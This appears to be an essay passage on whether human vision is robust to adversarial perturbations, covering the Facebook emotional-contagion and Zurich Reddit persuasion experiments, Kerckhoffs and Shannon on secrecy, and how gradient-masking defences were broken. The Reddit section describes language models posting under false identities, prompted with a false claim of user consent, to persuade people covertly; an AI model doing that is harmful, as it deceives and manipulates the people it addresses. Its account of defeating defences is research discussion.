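*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users during one week in January 2012. For some users, Facebook's software left out each post containing positive words with a probability between 10% and 90%. For others, it did the same with posts containing negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose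 by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 39,000 people per group, far more than any of the perturbation experiments recruited. Facebook's experiment had about 155,000 per group.

The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided its review programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in published research, the paper's editor said the researchers had described the review as covering a "pre-existing dataset". However, the paper credits all three researchers, including the two from Cornell, with designing the research.

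The journal published a formal notice of concern but did not withdraw the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, although the journal's policy was to follow it. He added that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

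The second experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Zurich, reports that language models replied to 1,061 posts. For one group of posts, another model first guessed the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, and 478 remained. The people who had written the posts marked 18% of the personalized replies as having changed their view, compared with 17% of the replies written without personal information and 3% of ordinary users' comments.

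The researchers planned to tell the forum only after the experiment ended. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' false identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

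Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the work in 2024 as part of a project on political polarization. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

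Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but confirmed that the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results and that the ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process.

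The Decoder reports that the committee judged the risks to be minimal. Under the American conditions for a waiver, a board would also have had to decide whether secretly guessing someone's politics, and then using the guess to persuade them, harms their rights.

### What restrains an attacker

Criminals do not apply for ethics approval, and the Common Rule does not cover some lawful organizations either. It does not apply to privately funded research that no federal department regulates, and its definition of research excludes authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions. These organizations may still have to obey other laws and the terms of the websites they use. But website operators can enforce their terms only after they notice a breach, and the Zurich researchers report that no forum user raised a concern about AI-written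 comments during the experiment.

An attacker who controls a large website may not have to pay for answers. If 689,003 users each made 12 relevant choices between pictures, they would supply more than the 7.9 million answers that the full-image search needs. Clicks are probably less informative than answers to a direct question. If they were correct only 51% of the time, the search would need about 197 million, or nearly 290 per user, but a website that people visit daily could still collect that many. The search would fail if no small perturbation fools users. But because such a company would not have to pay wages for the search, published experiments are a poor guide to what it could discover.

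Surrogate models reduce the need for human answers further. In the Reddit experiment, the models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model compared them in pairs, and only the winner went online. Over 1,061 posts, that replaced about 16,000 human comparisons. Researchers attacking human vision can do the same with robustly trained networks, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did. The price of a trial and the rules on consent then limit the search only when researchers test the finished pictures on people, which takes far fewer trials.

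An attacker may also need only an effect too weak to fool any particular person. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a small bias can be reliable across a population and that software can produce the altered images automatically. The two-percentage-point shift from their smallest perturbations would mean 20,000 extra choices among a million people. The researchers leave open whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy.

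## Whether a defence that depends on secrecy counts as robustness

People resist attack partly because attackers lack gradients, a copy of the observer, or enough of the observer's answers. Security engineers distrust this kind of protection because an attacker may later obtain what is missing. Their rule for judging it is older than computers, and machine-learning researchers adopted it after a series of apparently strong defences turned out to depend on the attacker's ignorance. How far the rule applies to people depends on what "robust" means.

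### From ciphers to classifiers

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. He objected to relying on the secrecy of code books, tables and machines, because so many soldiers handle them that any battle might expose them. Some officers replied that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours. Kerckhoffs answered that an enemy who breaks one message can at once read every later message in the same key, and that nobody can count on changing keys throughout a long campaign.

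Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that the second requirement became famous as "no security through obscurity", but that people often forget the clause about replacing the key.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because designers must expect an enemy to discover the system. In his theory, a cipher is a set of possible transformations, and the key selects one. A cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, since an enemy who knows the system can read messages as easily as the intended recipient.

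In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made it the guiding principle for testing defences against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except, perhaps, a small secret. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness on every query is an acceptable secret as long as the attacker knows its distribution. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the test because the attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

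*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), published a year earlier, did the most to establish the rule. It examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful slope but did not remove the perturbations that fool the network. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The table shows three of these defences, attacked with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value.

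| Defence | Why gradient attacks failed | How the new attack worked | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | The encoding moves in jumps, so it has no slope | Compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Resize and pad each image at random | Each gradient describes only one random version | Average gradients over many random versions | 32.8% | 0% |
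| Clean each image with a generative network | Gradients fade away over a very long computation | Compute gradients through a simpler approximation of the cleaning step | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced the resizing defence had described an attack on many more random versions as "computationally impossible". The two defences that held up both trained the network on adversarial examples, which changes what the network learns.

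Researchers now expect every new defence to face adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen defences, but says some of the underlying techniques may still have merit. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) calls any defence that fails against adaptive attacks "security by obscurity".

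Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. Three involve comparing another attack with a gradient attack on the same target, which is impossible with a person. The other two are that very large changes fail to reach 100% success and that raising the perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful. People show neither sign, since swapping the whole picture always works and larger perturbations from robustly trained surrogates misled people more often. But the absence of these two signs means little, because Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs miss some cases even in networks. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), researchers usually distinguish real robustness from difficulty of attack by comparing white-box with black-box results,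 but nobody has a white-box result for a human.

### Which parts of a brain are the design and which are the key

The public design of human vision is what people have in common: the general layout of the visual system, the habits it learns from ordinary scenes, and the judgements most observers agree on. An attacker can study all of this using paid volunteers, monkeys or published neural networks. Billions of people share this design, so it is something Kerckhoffs thought no army could keep secret.

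Several other properties of an observer might serve as a key. The table shows whether each one meets the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret.

| What the attacker may not know | Can it be replaced? | Can the attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| The internal noise on the next trial | Yes, every trial brings new noise | No, only its typical size |
| What the observer has just seen | Yes, within seconds or minutes | Often, and the attacker may have chosen it |
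| What the observer has learned over a lifetime | Only by slow further learning | Gradually, from answers |
| Lasting individual differences in the visual system | No | Gradually, from answers |

Only the noise meets both conditions. It may still give little protection, because the random resizing in the ICLR case was an equally legitimate secret, and an attacker defeated it by averaging.

Individual differences are more like the fixed random vector, because every answer reveals a little about them. Shannon calculated how much intercepted text an enemy needs to narrow the plausible solutions to one. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet about 30 letters of text are enough. A key's security depends on its size relative to the information that leaks with each message.

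The same calculation is possible for a human observer. By the information limit from query theory, finding a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with a person's most sensitive direction takes about 21 bits in a 100-dimensional search space. If answers are right 55% of the time, each one provides 0.0072 bits, so the attacker needs at least 2,900 answers. At the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants, one volunteer could give that many in about five hours. Searching the full image space would take millions of answers, so the protection from secrecy depends almost entirely on whether the attacker can find a small space that contains the sensitive direction. Wei and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that attackers can learn personal differences at a practical rate.

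Individual differences limit the damage from a successful attack. Kerckhoffs worried about systems that many people share, because one loss exposes everyone. An attacker who finds a weakness peculiar to one observer has learned little about the next, but the attacker can instead target weaknesses that people share. If two people's most sensitive directions have a cosine of 0.5, an attacker who knew nothing about their individual differences would need a perturbation only about 40% larger than one who knew them fully.

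A more serious problem is that people cannot replace their visual system after someone has built a good model of it, whereas a company that discovers a weakness in its network can retrain it. People's vision does change as they learn and adapt, but they can't choose when, and the weakness may remain. A surrogate fitted to someone this year might still work on them next year, much as one broken message exposed all the later ones in Kerckhoffs's army. If most people shared the weakness, there would be no way to retrain them all.

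Any secret that could be replaced would have to be kept outside the viewer's head. Software could resize or blur pictures at random before displaying them. The ICLR case suggests that an attacker who knew the distribution of these changes and had a good model of the viewer could get around this defence by averaging over the changes.

### Three claims that go by the name of robustness

People who disagree about human robustness are often defending different claims:

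- no small perturbation exists that would change a person's usual answer
- no attacker with realistic means could find such a perturbation
- people rarely misjudge the pictures they actually meet

Carlini and colleagues warn that a claim of robustness is often unfalsifiable unless it specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos is falsifiable because it is a version of the first claim with a stated budget. A single picture would refute it, regardless of how the attacker obtained the picture. The representation explanation is also a version of the first claim.

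The robustness of human vision is untested, so we shouldn't assume it. Showing that a system is robust means showing that no attack works and, short of a proof, the only evidence is the failure of determined attempts to find one. No one has run an adaptive attack on human vision with anything like the access that attackers had to the ICLR defences.

Everyday life doesn't test human vision the way an optimized attack would, because the images people see vary without regard to the viewer's weaknesses. Someone who makes three glances a second through the waking hours of 80 years takes in about five billion images. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random change with a cosine of even 0.1 to the most damaging direction lies 39 standard deviations from the average, so no lifetime would include one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that researchers scrutinize machines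 closely but seldom question the human standard. It calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring others against an inflated idea of what people can do.

This argument removes a reason for believing that human representations are stable, without showing that they are fragile. The record of broken defences doesn't provide a base rate for brains either, because engineers built those defences to score well against gradient attacks, and hiding the gradient was the easiest way to do so. Human vision didn't evolve under such attacks, so there was no selection pressure to hide gradients. A visual system could still hide them by accident, as some of the defences did.

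Noise, memory and change over time are real defences, because any attacker will face a human observer who has them. Carlini and colleagues insist that evaluators should attack the complete system, which here includes these traits. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that active defences, such as remembering earlier queries, are the proper counterpart to label-only attacks and a necessary complement to hardening the model itself. Human noise is also harder to average away than a network's. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network that switched off units at random, they averaged ten gradients per step with almost no extra effort, because they had a copy of the network. An attacker without a good surrogate model of the person has to get every sample from the person, who remembers the pictures and changes in the meantime.

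Athalye and colleagues would not accept that a defence is robust just because it is hard to attack. In their view, making an attack take ten times as long does not make the defence more robust. Cryptographers are more lenient. Kerckhoffs asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, and Shannon devoted a third of his paper to ciphers that an enemy could solve in principle, but only with an enormous amount of work.

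By the cryptographers' standard, the protection is real but weak. The most demanding search considered under query theory needs 119 million answers for one good gradient estimate, which is about the number of guesses needed to try every 27-bit key. Modern ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, whereas the number of answers grows only in proportion to the dimension of the search or its square, and a good surrogate can make most of them unnecessary.

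Measured robustness also depends on the success criterion. In their strictest tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a success only if a randomized network got it wrong ten times out of ten. If an altered picture made a person answer wrongly 80% of the time, independently on each trial, it would pass that test only about 11% of the time. The person would look robust even though their usual answer is wrong. It would be fairer to the attacker to count an image as a success if it causes errors on most trials.

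Most of this does not change a network's representations. The query-matching defence Blacklight protected a vision transformer without changing any of its parameters, so a fragile network can become harder to attack while its representations stay the same. Early noise is the exception, because it can change what a network learns.

Requiring a defence to work even when the attacker knows the whole system is the wrong standard for an organism. Natural selection rewarded animals for recognizing food and danger in scenes that occur, and until recently nobody could compute a perturbation against them. Protecting a network against such perturbations usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. A visual system that lost accuracy in this way would have been worse, since the protection had no benefit. Carlini and colleagues themselves ask that security claims assume a realistic adversary.

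Camouflage is a kind of attack on animal perception. It evolves through predators' mistakes, which amounts to a very long search where each encounter shows only whether the predator spotted the prey. But camouflage involves much larger changes than those discussed here, so it does not show how an animal would respond to tiny ones.

Anyone who rejects worst-case tests for people also has to give them up for networks, and compare the two on ordinary images and distortions instead. Nobody designs these distortions for either side, so unequal access can't explain the result. Wichmann and Geirhos review such comparisons. In an early one, people could still name at least half of the objects, out of 16 categories, in pixel noise that reduced three networks to guessing. A 2021 study compared 52 networks with people over more than 85,000 trials. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came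 close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it overall, but none came close on blurred images. Even the best networks agreed with people about which images were hard only about half as well as people agreed with one another.

People and those networks therefore process images differently, but this evidence doesn't show which would withstand a small perturbation designed against it. The evolutionary argument can support the claim about ordinary pictures, and for most of history it also supported the claim about realistic attackers. That second claim is weaker now that attackers can use robustly trained surrogates to mislead people, as Shannon's remark about the long run would suggest. For the claim about representations, an all-knowing attacker is a way of measuring the largest possible effect, so it doesn't matter whether the organism ever faced one.

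### Equal access in one direction or the other

Psychologists who compare infants, animals and adults have long dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing competence from performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, while performance is what it does in a particular test, which also depends on limits such as memory, eyesight or motor control. For example, infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they have some competence that their poor motor control hides.

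Limits on the attacker in an adversarial test can hide a person's weakness. The test measures performance, meaning the person's answers under the attacks tried so far, rather than competence, meaning the stability of their representations. A typical comparison uses a network's gradients to create an adversarial picture and then shows that picture to a person, who naturally copes better because the attack was designed for the network.

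Firestone describes a parallel from ordinary object recognition. People's ability to name an object from a small patch of a photograph drops sharply when the patch shrinks slightly, while networks' accuracy declines gradually. Researchers had chosen these patches by testing people, though they at first took the result for a deep difference between people and networks. When others chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

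A fair comparison between humans and networks has to give both attackers equal access. Researchers can limit an attacker of the network to the access they would have against a person, or give an attacker of the person something close to gradients. Only the second approach measures how stable human representations are, and so far researchers have only approximated it, using surrogate models and neural recordings from monkeys.

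A fair comparison between people and networks also has to account for the effects of screens and eyes. A change of about 0.0003 per pixel value can fool ResNet-50, but that is a thirteenth of the smallest step on an ordinary 8-bit display, so rounding would erase nearly all of it before it reached a viewer. This protects people from an attacker who has to use such a display, but it doesn't show that their representations are robust, because the perturbation never reaches them. To compare representations, researchers should round and blur the images before attacking the network.

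The answers people are allowed to give also affect the results. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people patterns that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When asked to choose from a list of the network's labels, people chose the network's answer more often than chance. Wichmann and Geirhos object that anticipating a network's answer is very different from being fooled by the picture. They are right, and for the same reason we can't tell what someone sees from a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile" alone.

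People and networks can still differ when they are tested under equal conditions. Firestone's example is a test of nine convolutional networks on whether two shapes are the same. The task gave people no advantage in eyesight or in the available answers. People learn one version of it from about six examples, but the best network was still close to chance after a million. A comparable test for perturbations would require attacks of similar quality on people and networks, using images that both can register. If it still took much larger changes to fool people than standard networks, the attacker's ignorance could no longer explain the gap.
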